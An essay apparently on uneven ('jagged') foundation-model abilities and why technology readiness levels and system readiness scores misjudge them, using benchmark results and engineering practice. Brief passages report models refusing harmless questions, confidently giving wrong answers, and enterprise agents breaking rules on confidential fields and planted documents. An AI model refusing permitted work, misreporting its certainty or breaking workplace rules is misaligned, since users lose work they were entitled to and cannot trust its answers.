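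Performance is also uneven within a single kind of expert work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how well coding agents do parts of its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An engineer might well rank these jobs in the same order of difficulty. If so, the agents are uneven but not jagged, since their strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern.

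### What earlier experiments found

The abilities of AI systems were uneven before chatbots. Besides Moravec's 1988 remark, Morris and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 model that could do complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

The experiment that made the word "jagged" popular measured how people performed with a model, not how the model performed alone. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic work and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work than those without it. On another task, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The researchers chose that task because they expected the model to get it wrong, so the result shows that such tasks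 exist but not how common they are. It also shows that professionals may not notice when they are working on one.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models from three families on questions graded by how hard people find them. Questions that were easy for people tended to be easy for the models too, which is evidence against the strongest claims about jaggedness. But even the largest models made errors at every level of difficulty, including the lowest. The newer models also declined fewer questions than the older ones and more often gave plausible but wrong answers.

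Later models have largely fixed the old weakness in arithmetic. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra got 16 right answers out of 16 on 98.3% of the mathematical and symbolic sets, its best category. Visual questions are now the main weakness. Models also still tend to answer when they don't know the answer. The 18 models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues counted as wrong answers, though some hedged. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. A second model that labelled the same answers found less hedging overall, but the three companies came in the same order.

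### The case for one general ability

There is also good evidence that a single number can capture much of the difference between models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the scores fitted a general factor, a single underlying quantity that raises or lowers all the scores together. Psychologists find a similar factor in human intelligence tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on the same pattern. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty.

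Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained the results better than one. They identified these factors as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

The results of *Humanity's First Exam* also fit a strong general factor. The 18 models' rankings on mathematical and symbolic questions and on visual questions have a correlation of about 0.9. Some of this correlation comes from small models that are poor at everything, but among the nine best models it is still high, at about 0.7.

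Models' scores can share a general factor even when every model is much weaker in some areas than in others. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 on mathematics, and 20, 40 and 60 on pictures. The scores are perfectly correlated, yet each model is 40 points worse at pictures. A buyer can use the general factor to choose among the three, but not to judge whether the chosen model can do a job that involves pictures, which is what a readiness rating has to establish.

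The general factor also has exceptions. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores higher than GPT-6.1 Terra on mathematical and symbolic sets (93.3% to 86.6%) but lower on visual sets (47.9% to 71.4%). A firm that chose between them using a mathematics test would get the weaker model for reading photographs.

Another argument against jaggedness is that larger models might become dependable on easy questions as a matter of course. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide some support for this. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the resulting error into two parts:

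error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that comes from its typical answer being wrong, and variance is the part that comes from its answers changing between tries. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Hägele and colleagues calculated what share of the total error was variance.

The test used Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and a benchmark of general knowledge. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

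However, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. An "easy" question was one that the model could answer with little reasoning, however hard people would find it. The result is good evidence that larger models become dependable on questions that are easy for models, but we can infer little from it about bunched keys or steaming mugs, which are easy for people.

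Consistent errors are also harder to remove by asking the same question again. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Averaging would help a firm that uses an erratic model such as Flash-Lite, but it would correct almost none of the errors on the 2% of questions that Astra gets wrong nearly every time.

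### When the scoring creates the pattern

Some results that look like jagged ability come from how researchers score tasks. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) gave four older models 263 text tasks covering 35 workplace skills. The models appeared to do better as the work got harder, scoring 53.2 out of 100 on easy tasks, 59.0 on medium ones and 61.0 on hard ones.

Jadhav and Danve themselves say the gap is an artefact. Their scoring program rewarded complete, detailed and well-structured answers, and hard tasks drew longer answers. The program also added a "difficulty-adjusted bonus" of up to two points out of ten, which may have widened the gap.

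The same caution applies to the comparison of skills. Mathematics and programming scored highest, at 73.2 and 71.8, and active listening scored lowest, at 42.2. But the program gave extra credit for calculations in mathematics tasks and for working code in programming tasks, so these scores are weak evidence that models are better at mathematics than at listening, although they may be.

Grading is a smaller problem in *Humanity's First Exam*, where most questions have short, definite answers. When Kelly and colleagues had another company's model check the wrong answers, it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. Refusals had a larger effect on some models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless, and this lowered its score for 16 right answers from 67.4% to 63.0%. A user who needs an answer would also see a refusal as a failure, but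 it doesn't show whether the model can count.

The choice of questions affects the results more than the grading does. A researcher who collects questions that people find easy and models get wrong will find that models are jagged, just as one who collects long multiplications could make people look jagged. Such tests can prove that weak spots exist and locate some of them, but they cannot measure how much of ordinary work falls into a weak spot.

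### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

On the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, most newer models are much more reliable than their predecessors. The table compares models from the same product lines by how often they got all 16 answers right. Kelly and colleagues used none of these models to select the questions, so the older ones were not disadvantaged by being part of that process.

| Product line | Older model | Newer model |
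|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Sol | GPT-5.6: 54.2% | GPT-6.2: 86.9% |
| OpenAI Terra | GPT-5.6: 39.0% | GPT-6.1: 76.4% |
| OpenAI Luna | GPT-5.6: 28.6% | GPT-6: 25.6% |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: 49.7% | 5.2: 73.7% |
| Claude Opus | 5: 47.3% | 5.5: 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5: 32.9% | 5.5: 67.6% |

The weakest category of foundation models has been catching up with the strongest. Higher scores alone would not cause this, since a model could improve by the same amount in every category. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40 points lower on visual sets than on mathematical and symbolic ones, and Fable 5.2 scored 21 points lower. For OpenAI's Astra models, the difference fell from 19 points in GPT-6 to 8 in GPT-6.2. Part of this narrowing is unavoidable, because a model that already scores over 90% in its best category has little room to improve there. Morris and colleagues' index of jaggedness was also lower for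 the later of two Gemini models, though they calculated it from only two tests.

The progress may look greater than it is. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models from the first half of 2026 got wrong, and older models from the same companies probably share some of those models' blind spots. Newer models may have other blind spots that these questions do not test. How uneven a model seems depends heavily on which simple tasks it is given. For example, Claude Fable 5 failed nearly all the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers*, while its successor, Fable 5.1, got 85.7% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try.

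Reliability may also be improving more slowly in longer work. Kelly and colleagues cite research by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues (2026), which found that AI agents' consistency between runs and robustness to small changes had improved more slowly than their accuracy. A small weakness is more likely to spoil the result when an agent takes many steps.

The unevenness on short, simple questions is now small and shrinking for the best models, but it is still large for others. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, also a current model, scores 45 points lower on visual sets than on mathematical and symbolic ones. GPT-6 Luna, a small, fast model that a firm might pick for routine work, did no better than the version before it.

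## Why passing hard tests does not vouch for easy tasks

Nobody can test a system on every task it will meet, so a level is useful only if readers can infer from it how the system will do on untested tasks. With a capability scale, readers expect a system that passes hard tasks to pass easier ones too. With a readiness scale such as TRLs, they expect a system that worked in a realistic trial to work in ordinary use. Jagged ability weakens both inferences.

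### Ladders of difficulty

In the 1940s the social scientist Louis Guttman worked out when a single number can represent a whole set of results. Suppose a teacher tests pupils on addition, multiplication and long division. If every pupil who can do long division can also multiply, and every pupil who can multiply can also add, then a pupil's score out of three shows exactly which skills they have. Tests with this property form a cumulative scale, or Guttman scale.

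If five tasks are ranked by how hard people find them, a system that scores 3 on a cumulative scale passes the three easiest and fails the other two.

| | Task 1 (easiest) | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a score of 3 predicts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A jagged system that scores 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The jagged system has the same score, but the prediction is right about only one of its five results. The coefficient of reproducibility measures how well scores predict results:

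reproducibility = 1 − (wrong predictions / all responses)

For this system it is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. Researchers normally calculate it over everyone who took the test. Some count errors more leniently, as the smallest number of results that would have to change to make the pattern cumulative. Here that number is two, which gives 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

A high coefficient can still hide the failures that matter most to a reader. Suppose a system passes 99 of 100 tasks and fails only the easiest, which an employer would be least likely to check. Its score of 99 predicts that it would fail only the hardest task, so two of the 100 predictions are wrong and the coefficient is 0.98.

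Whether tasks form a cumulative scale also depends on who takes the test. Arithmetic tasks nearly form one for schoolchildren, because long division involves multiplication and schools teach multiplication first. Foundation models do not follow a school curriculum, so researchers have to check whether the same order holds for these models.

### Whether hard successes predict easy ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, checked this directly. They took 732 easy questions in mathematics, programming and instruction following, and made a harder version of each that required everything the easy one did and something more. One easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows, and asks for the number of windows. For each model, they estimated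 the chance of getting the easy question *a* right, given that the model had got the harder question *b* right:

consistency = Σ P(a)P(b) / Σ P(b)

P is the chance of a right answer on a single try, and the sums run over all the pairs. If a model that solved the harder problem always solved the easier one too, its consistency would be 100%. GPT-4 Turbo came first among 19 models with an average of 92.2%, but it scored only 88.1% in programming, which means that when it solved the harder problem, it failed the easier one about one time in eight. Yang and colleagues traced some of its inconsistencies to misread questions and distracting details.

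These models are now well out of date. Those that did better on the hard questions were usually more consistent too, which supports people who defend difficulty levels. But the best reason to expect a strong model to do easy tasks is its record on easy tasks, because success on a hard question adds little to what testers already know. GPT-4 Turbo got 85.5% of the easy programming questions right overall, and learning that it had solved the harder version of a question raises the estimated chance that it solves the easy one by only 2.6 points. For Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, the same information raises the estimate from 14.9% to 63.1%.

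Pairs like these are also the best case for a maturity scale, because the easy question is part of the hard one. Most scales rank tasks that share few steps, and people judge which are harder. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators sorted 406 questions on Indian financial regulation into easy, medium and hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the 12 models. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic, median accuracy was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics with models' accuracy and found a correlation of −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as rated difficulty rose.

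Some human rankings of difficulty do match how models perform. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems that people have graded for difficulty from 1 to 5. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the problems' difficulty from models' answers and found that the median estimate rose with the human grade, apart from a few exceptions such as the easiest geometry problems. In *TopoBench* (2026), a set of spatial logic puzzles, nearly every model did much worse on the medium and hard puzzles than on the easy ones.

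Both tests cover one narrow field, where a harder problem probably requires more of the same kind of reasoning. Cumulative scales for people are also found mainly in narrow fields. Even in a narrow field, average accuracy that falls as problems get harder is a weaker pattern than a cumulative scale, because a model can do better on easy problems overall and still fail some of the easiest.

Researchers could instead rank tasks by how difficult they are for models. *RIDE* does this with answers from 35 models, using a statistical method that gives some models' answers more weight than others, whereas a simple failure rate weights them all equally. Such a ranking should fit models better, but readers could no longer use their experience of people to guess which tasks lie below a given level. Asking models to rank the tasks would not restore the human order. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*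 (2025), models' estimates of the difficulty of exam questions agreed more closely with one another than with the questions' actual difficulty for students.

### What a clean trial shows

TRLs do not require tasks to be ordered by difficulty, because each level depends on how realistic the test conditions were. But a trial is good evidence about untested cases only if it samples cases in roughly the proportions that users will encounter.

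Suppose a parts supplier tests a model by having it count the parts in 300 photographs. The model counts correctly unless parts overlap, in which case it is wrong half the time. Staff laid the parts out neatly for the test, so on average only 1% of photographs taken this way show overlapping parts, compared with 20% of photographs taken in the warehouse.

chance of an error on a trial photograph = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

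chance of a trial with no errors = (1 − 0.005)^300 ≈ 22%

error rate in the warehouse = 0.20 × 0.5 = 10%

A model that miscounts one warehouse photograph in ten therefore has a better than one-in-five chance of completing the supplier's trial without an error.

Statisticians often interpret a flawless trial with the "rule of three". If n cases produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce a flawless trial only about 5% of the time. For 300 photographs, the limit is 1%, a tenth of the true error rate in the warehouse. The limit is correct for photographs like those in the trial, which have an error rate of 0.5%, but it does not apply to a warehouse with a different mix of photographs.

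Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that they can also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. The subgroup that matters to the supplier is photographs with overlapping parts, and the trial would contain about three of them. That is too few for the rule of three, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63% on the error rate. The model could therefore count all three correctly and still get half of such photographs wrong.

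When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Someone buying a jagged model should also ask how closely the trial cases resembled their own.

If the supplier knew how far the two mixes of photographs could differ, it could correct the limit. For example, if no kind of photograph is more than 20 times as common in the warehouse as in the trial, the error rate in the warehouse can be at most 20 times as high. The limit of 1% then becomes 20%, which is valid but too loose to justify using the model.

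A representative sample helps more than a larger one. If the supplier drew just 30 photographs at random from the warehouse, the model would have only a 4% chance of making no errors. A trial with 3,000 neat photographs would almost certainly turn up some errors, but the measured error rate would be about 0.5%.

A trial can also make a model look worse than it is. *M-GATE* (2026) tested models on grammatical errors chosen for being especially hard to detect, and some did little better than chance. The same models reliably detected ordinary errors, scoring between 0.68 and 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

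An AI agent's success at realistic work in one department may not predict how it will do in another. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested whether AI agents followed the rules in office work. The models that never broke the rules when handling patient-record tickets or refunds often broke them when handling confidential fields and planted documents, while Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern.

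### Users who cannot see the weak spots

The supplier could avoid most of its errors if it knew that overlapping parts were the problem. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses economic theory to work out what such knowledge is worth. He imagines all possible tasks as points on a line. At some scattered points the AI knows the right answer, and between them it has to interpolate. The right answer varies randomly along the line, so the AI's guesses are least reliable in the middle of a long gap. For a task at distances d and e from the nearest known points on either side, the expected squared error is

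error = de / (d + e)

Averaged over a gap of length X, this comes to X/6, so the average error grows in proportion to the length of the gap.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose that the spans between them are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of the distance on the long spans. Weighted by distance, the average span they are standing on is

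0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Its size depends on how uneven the gaps are:

average gap a user meets = average gap × (1 + CV²)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. When the known points are scattered at random, CV is 1, and the gaps users encounter are on average twice as long as the mean gap. A benchmark with one question per gap would then show only half the expected error users experience.

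This matters most to what Gans calls a blind user, who cannot tell which tasks fall into long gaps and has to use the AI for everything or nothing. He gives a perfect answer a value of 1 and doing without the AI a value of 0. An answer with expected squared error σ² has a value of 1 − σ²/q, where q is the error at which the user would do just as well without the AI. When λ known points per unit of length are scattered at random, a blind user benefits only if q is greater than 1/(3λ).

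A user who can see the gaps skips any task whose expected error is above q, and so benefits from even a poor model. When a user who cannot see the gaps just breaks even, a user who can see them gets an average value per task of about a third of a perfect answer, by Gans's formula. A warning that a photograph is likely to cause trouble could therefore make a model worth using before it is accurate enough to use without warnings.

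The model also predicts a conflict inside organisations, where managers who rely on a benchmark with one question per gap may adopt an AI that their workers would be better off without, because long gaps come up more often in the work than in the benchmark. Adding known points does not remove the discrepancy. If the engineers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones.

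Gans does not test these predictions on data, and the factor of two depends on his assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about subjects that the training data covers well, they will meet fewer long gaps. A factor of two is also small compared with the supplier's problem, where the error rate in use was 20 times the rate in the trial. How a team picks its trial cases could easily matter more than the inspection paradox.

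Users can learn where an AI's weak spots are, and the best strategy in Gans's model is to keep testing wherever they are least sure. Gans calls his main result on this a "speed limit" on learning, but the theorem guarantees a minimum speed, because it caps the uncertainty left after a given number of tests. The guarantee is much weaker when tasks can differ in many ways, which fits his observation that people learn an AI's limits faster in structured work than in open-ended work. Cautious users may learn even more slowly, because they use the AI only where they already trust it and so get no evidence about other tasks.

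### Tiny average errors and large failures

Gans attributes weak spots to gaps in what the AI knows. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, found other causes by training small neural networks on a game in which he could calculate every correct answer. In each round, a network receives a board that counts as low, neutral or high depending on one total. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network must predict the probabilities that the next board will be low, neutral or high, which depend on whether the switch is on.

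On ordinary sequences of boards, the three networks were almost perfect, with average errors between 0.00007 and 0.00030 bits, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that used only the current board. Tsiokos then constructed sequences in which up to eight neutral boards followed a high or low one, so the networks had to remember the switch. Each network's largest error was about 0.25, measured as the share of probability assigned to the wrong outcomes. The predictor that used only the current board did better, with a largest error of 0.188.

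The correct probabilities for "on" and "off" differ by exactly 0.25, so a network that had the switch the wrong way round would make this error. The ordinary test was very unlikely to reveal such a problem in the longest sequences. A quarter of boards are neutral, so eight neutral boards in a row come up about once in 65,000 attempts, and the test took an average across 60,000 positions.

In a later experiment, Tsiokos checked how three more networks classified all 24,435 possible boards. Together they made 473 mistakes, 433 of them on boards with totals close to a cutoff between two categories. Training on more boards near the cutoffs did not reliably fix the problem.

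Gaps in the training data cannot explain all of these failures. Some networks had learned to calculate the totals fairly well but had no direct way to use them in their predictions. When Tsiokos added a connection without changing the training data, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Some networks failed his tests even when he gave them the exact totals.

These networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and he trained three for each condition, so larger models may fail for different reasons. The constructed sequences show that failures exist, but not how often they would occur in ordinary play. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a system can pass a large test with a tiny average error and still fail badly on inputs that follow the same rules.

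### Untested corners in hardware and in models

A defender of TRLs could reply that hardware also goes untested in some conditions. Engineers rate a helicopter without flying it in every combination of wind, load and temperature. They narrow the gaps by stress testing, sampling likely weak points, and applying physical theory.

One severe stress test of a physical part can cover many milder cases, because a bracket that holds a heavy load will normally hold a lighter one. Some parts survive strong shaking but crack under weaker shaking at their natural frequency, but engineers understand resonance, so they know to test a range of frequencies. With a jagged foundation model, a question that is harder for people is not necessarily a more severe test, so a model that answers it correctly may still fail easier ones.

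Models can be stress-tested by running the same prompts repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model to the same 90 prompts, then multiplied the failure rate by the expected number of requests to estimate how many failures a deployment would produce. These estimates could differ by a factor of ten or more between models with similar benchmark scores. Repetition can show that a model answers a prompt in the set inconsistently, but it cannot reveal a weakness that none of the 90 prompts tests.

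Teams can also use targeted sampling, which is in one respect easier than for hardware because running thousands of cases doesn't wear anything out. Most of the effort goes into establishing the right answers. A team needs both deliberate searches and random samples of real work. Deliberate searches, like the one Kelly and colleagues carried out for *Humanity's First Exam*, find weak spots but don't show how often users will run into them. Random samples give a good estimate of the overall failure rate but can miss rare weak spots.

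Models are furthest behind on theory. Tsiokos's results suggest a useful rule that software testers already follow, which is to test near the points where the correct answer changes. A firm whose model approves invoices up to $10,000 should try it on invoices for $9,999 and $10,001. But counting bolts in a photograph has no such cutoff, and no theory predicts which photographs a model is likely to miscount.

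The parts supplier can make up for some of this by testing the model on random photographs from its own warehouse, adding awkward ones on purpose, and using the model only for the kinds of photograph it has tested. It would still rely on its staff to recognise when a new photograph is of a different kind.

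## Combining uneven parts into one level

Testing each kind of task separately leaves a team with several ratings, but the manager who approves the system usually wants one. Suppose a consultancy wants a foundation model to write software audit reports. The model has to draft the text, review the client's code, read performance charts and count table entries such as failed tests. An assessment team rates drafting at TRL 9, code review at 8, chart reading at 6 and counting at 3. The consultancy requires level 7 or higher for any system used in client work.

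| Method | Result | Decision under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 3 | Keep the system away from clients and return to laboratory work on counting |
| Mean | 6.5 | Turn it down narrowly and run another trial |
| Median | 7 | Approve it narrowly |
| Maximum | 9 | Approve it as a proven system |

Which method fits depends on how the functions contribute to the job. The minimum fits if every report needs all four, because a wrong count makes the whole report wrong. The maximum would fit if the four were alternative ways of doing the same thing and the consultancy could pick the best.

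With a mean, strengths make up for weaknesses. The team could raise the mean to 7 by improving chart reading from 6 to 8, and the consultancy would then approve a system that still counts as badly as before. The median doesn't depend on how weak the weakest function is, so it would stay the same even if counting dropped to level 1.

The median of 7 is also questionable because no function is at level 7. It is the midpoint of the two middle ratings, the usual choice when the number of parts is even, but a midpoint has no fixed meaning on a scale that only ranks levels. The ratings show only that the middle lies somewhere between 6, which fails the policy, and 8, which passes.

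### Why averages of levels are unsound

TRL numbers convey only the order of the levels, so a sound conclusion should hold under any relabelling that keeps that order. A ranking by average can change. Suppose system A has two parts at level 5, and system B has one at level 2 and one at level 9. A averages 5 and B averages 5.5. If level 5 is relabelled as 6, and level 6 as 6.5 to keep the order, A averages 6 and B still averages 5.5, so A moves ahead without any new testing. Ranking by the minimum puts A above B under both sets of labels.

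Fahimian and Behdinan (2017), in *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design*, point out that letters could replace the numbers without losing any information about a technology's stage of development. Few people would try to average letters. GAO similarly calls the numbers on a related scale for manufacturing readiness "simply a convenient naming convention".

Data on seven NASA aeronautics technologies suggest that the levels are too unevenly spaced to average safely. Fahimian and Behdinan report that a fibre seal for propulsion systems took six years to go from level 5 to level 6, while a carbon thermal barrier took about ten weeks. If we convert levels to years of development since level 1 and then average them, the same pairs of parts can rank in opposite orders depending on which technology's history we use.

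| Measure of maturity | Average for parts at 4 and 5 | Average for parts at 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| TRL numbers | 4.5 | 4 |
| Years, at the thermal barrier's pace | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Years, at the fibre seal's pace | 4.75 | 6.25 |

In *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, Conrow (2011) estimated how far apart the levels are, to try to make arithmetic on them valid. He used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns comparisons between pairs of items into numerical weights. His values differed from the usual 1 to 9 by 166% on average. Fahimian and Behdinan object to an earlier version of this work because it is unclear how Conrow turned experts' opinions into numbers, and because he assumed one set of values would suit every technology. Their own data support the second objection, since the levels are spaced differently for each of the seven technologies.

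They also describe how Lee and Thomas (2003) tried to predict delays in 28 NASA space programmes from average TRLs, weighted by each component's share of the cost. The averages accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in delays. Fahimian and Behdinan suspect the arithmetic was at fault, but delays have many causes, so even a sound measure of maturity might not have predicted them much better.

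### What the minimum rule does well and badly

GAO tells teams to give a group of critical technologies the level of its lowest member, "not an average". NASA applies the same rule to systems, as do some readiness frameworks written for AI.

The rule is convenient for large programmes. GAO suggests that a programme with 100 critical technologies sort them into groups of 10 to 12. Under the minimum rule, the grouping doesn't affect the result, because the lowest group level is always the lowest level overall. An average of the group levels can change with the grouping. If the consultancy keeps drafting separate and puts the other three functions in one group, the groups average 9 and 5.67. The mean of those averages is 7.33, so the system passes the policy it failed at 6.5.

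Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, interviewed engineers and managers at seven organisations about how they use TRLs. A director at Raytheon liked the minimum rule, which practitioners call the "weakest link" method, because it quickly shows a programme manager where to put resources. An engineering manager at BP liked it less. If a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, needs new valves that nobody has tested under the sea, the valves are at level 3, and the rule puts the whole preventer at level 3 too. This alarms managers, although engineers could quickly raise the valves to level 5 by testing them in a pressure chamber.

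The BP manager's example shows that a level doesn't measure how hard a problem is to fix. It doesn't show that the 3 is wrong, because the evidence for the valves is missing. For one project, BP gave management a chart that sorted more than 500 components by level and by how difficult they would be to develop. The consultancy needs similar information, since a 3 for counting could mean a week's work or a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

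The minimum is also only an upper limit on a system's readiness, because parts that work separately may fail together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 partly because two technologies that engineers had evaluated independently used different units of measurement.

In *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) asked respondents to weigh 15 known problems with the scale against one another. The 113 people who completed the survey, most of them in aerospace, defence and government, judged the integration of components the most critical problem, followed by the maturity of interfaces. The lack of an overall measure for a system came fourth.

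### The system readiness level

*A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) proposes a measure that covers both the parts and their connections. It gives each connection between two technologies an integration readiness level (IRL). At IRL 1, engineers have identified an interface. At IRL 3, the technologies can exchange data that both can interpret. At IRL 6, they must specify what they are exchanging, including the units. At IRL 9, the connection has worked in a real mission.

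Sauser and colleagues divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that the values run from 0 to 1, and then calculate a score for each technology *i* in a system of *n* technologies:

SRL_i = (IRL_i1 × TRL_1 + IRL_i2 × TRL_2 + … + IRL_in × TRL_n) / n_i

Here n_i is the number of technologies that *i* connects to, including itself. A technology's connection to itself counts as 1, and two technologies with no connection get 0. The system readiness level (SRL) is the average of the scores:

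SRL = (SRL_1 + SRL_2 + … + SRL_n) / n

This method could apply to the audit reports if a separate program performed each of the four functions. The programs for code review, chart reading and counting would each connect to the drafting program at IRL 7, which becomes 0.78. The four TRLs become 1, 0.89, 0.67 and 0.33.

drafting = (1 + 0.78 × 0.89 + 0.78 × 0.67 + 0.78 × 0.33) / 4 = 0.62

code review = (0.89 + 0.78 × 1) / 2 = 0.83

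chart reading = (0.67 + 0.78 × 1) / 2 = 0.72

counting = (0.33 + 0.78 × 1) / 2 = 0.56

SRL = (0.62 + 0.83 + 0.72 + 0.56) / 4 = 0.68

Sauser and colleagues associate scores from 0.60 to 0.79 with system development and demonstration, the phase before production. The counting program is at level 3 but contributes 0.56, the equivalent of level 5, solely because it is connected to an excellent drafting program.

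Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, found the same flaw in an example with three technologies at TRLs 9, 6 and 6. One connection was at IRL 1, meaning engineers had barely defined it, and another was at IRL 7. The system scored 0.52. When Kujawski added a perfect connection between the first and third technologies, the system's score rose to 0.58, although no technology had improved and the poor connection remained. The third technology's own score rose from 0.59 to 0.73, above the 0.67 that its TRL of 6 would give it alone.

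Kujawski's more basic objection, in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level* (2013), is that the formula multiplies and averages ordinal numbers. He calls such operations "meaningless" and warns that the result could harm a system's development. Sauser and colleagues partly concede this. They compare the SRL to a student's grade point average, which also treats ordinal data as quantities, and say that comparing the SRLs of two different systems is questionable. A manager therefore can't rely on the SRL to choose between two products.

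However, Sauser and colleagues do not recommend judging a system by the SRL alone. In their example, a naval system with 20 technologies scores 0.76, but one technology scores only 0.58 despite being at TRL 9, because both of its connections are at IRL 5. An assessor who looked only at TRLs would have missed that. They also argue that a manager who looks only at the lowest score will overlook technologies that are ahead of the rest and could spare some of their funding.

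Both arguments are good reasons to record the connections and look at every score, but this can be done without multiplying the levels. Kujawski suggests two substitutes that need no arithmetic: a table showing how many technologies and connections are at each level, and a pair of minimums, the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL. As a pair of minimums, his own example scores (6, 1), which makes the poor connection obvious, and the four audit programs score (3, 7).

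McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, looked for better mathematics instead. They set out four properties that an SRL should have and found that tropical algebra has them. This algebra replaces addition with taking the smaller (or larger) of two numbers, and replaces multiplication with addition. Taking the smaller number requires only that the levels be ordered, but adding a TRL to an IRL still treats them as quantities, so the change doesn't fully answer Kujawski's criticism.

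Practical experience with the SRL is mixed. GAO says several development programmes have used the method successfully, though it has a shorter history than TRLs. A systems engineering team at John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that it tried the SRL on a project and gave up because the calculation "fell apart right away". A NASA technologist told the researchers that everybody wants a level for the whole system but nobody has come up with a useful one.

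Olechowski and colleagues doubt that one number can usefully describe a complex system, and they suggest better displays of all the component levels. Users in the later survey seem less concerned about displays, since they ranked visual representation as the least critical of the 15 problems. Popovich (2025), in *The TRA Tool*, says that taking the lowest or the average TRL oversimplifies, but his software for spacecraft engineers reports both, along with the SRL and a list of the technologies at the lowest level. For the consultancy, the name of the weakest function would be more useful than any of the three numbers.

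### Why a model's abilities are not parts

In practice, one foundation model would probably perform all four functions. Its abilities are much harder to rate separately than four programs or the Comanche helicopter's engine and helmet display, because nobody can remove a model's ability to count, test it alone and replace it with a better one.

There is also no agreed list of abilities. GAO tells teams to name critical technologies for the technology itself, not for its function. For an AI model, that rule produces a single entry with no single level. A list of the model's functions could go on indefinitely, whereas a hardware list is finite even when it covers every part. A consultant told Olechowski and colleagues that oil companies sometimes rate every nut and bolt, which produces very large spreadsheets.

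Abilities can also depend on one another. Reading a bar chart can involve counting the bars, and a draft may say that most of the tests failed, which depends on a count that nobody asked for. A model that earned its level 9 for drafting on letters and summaries may not perform at that level on reports full of figures.

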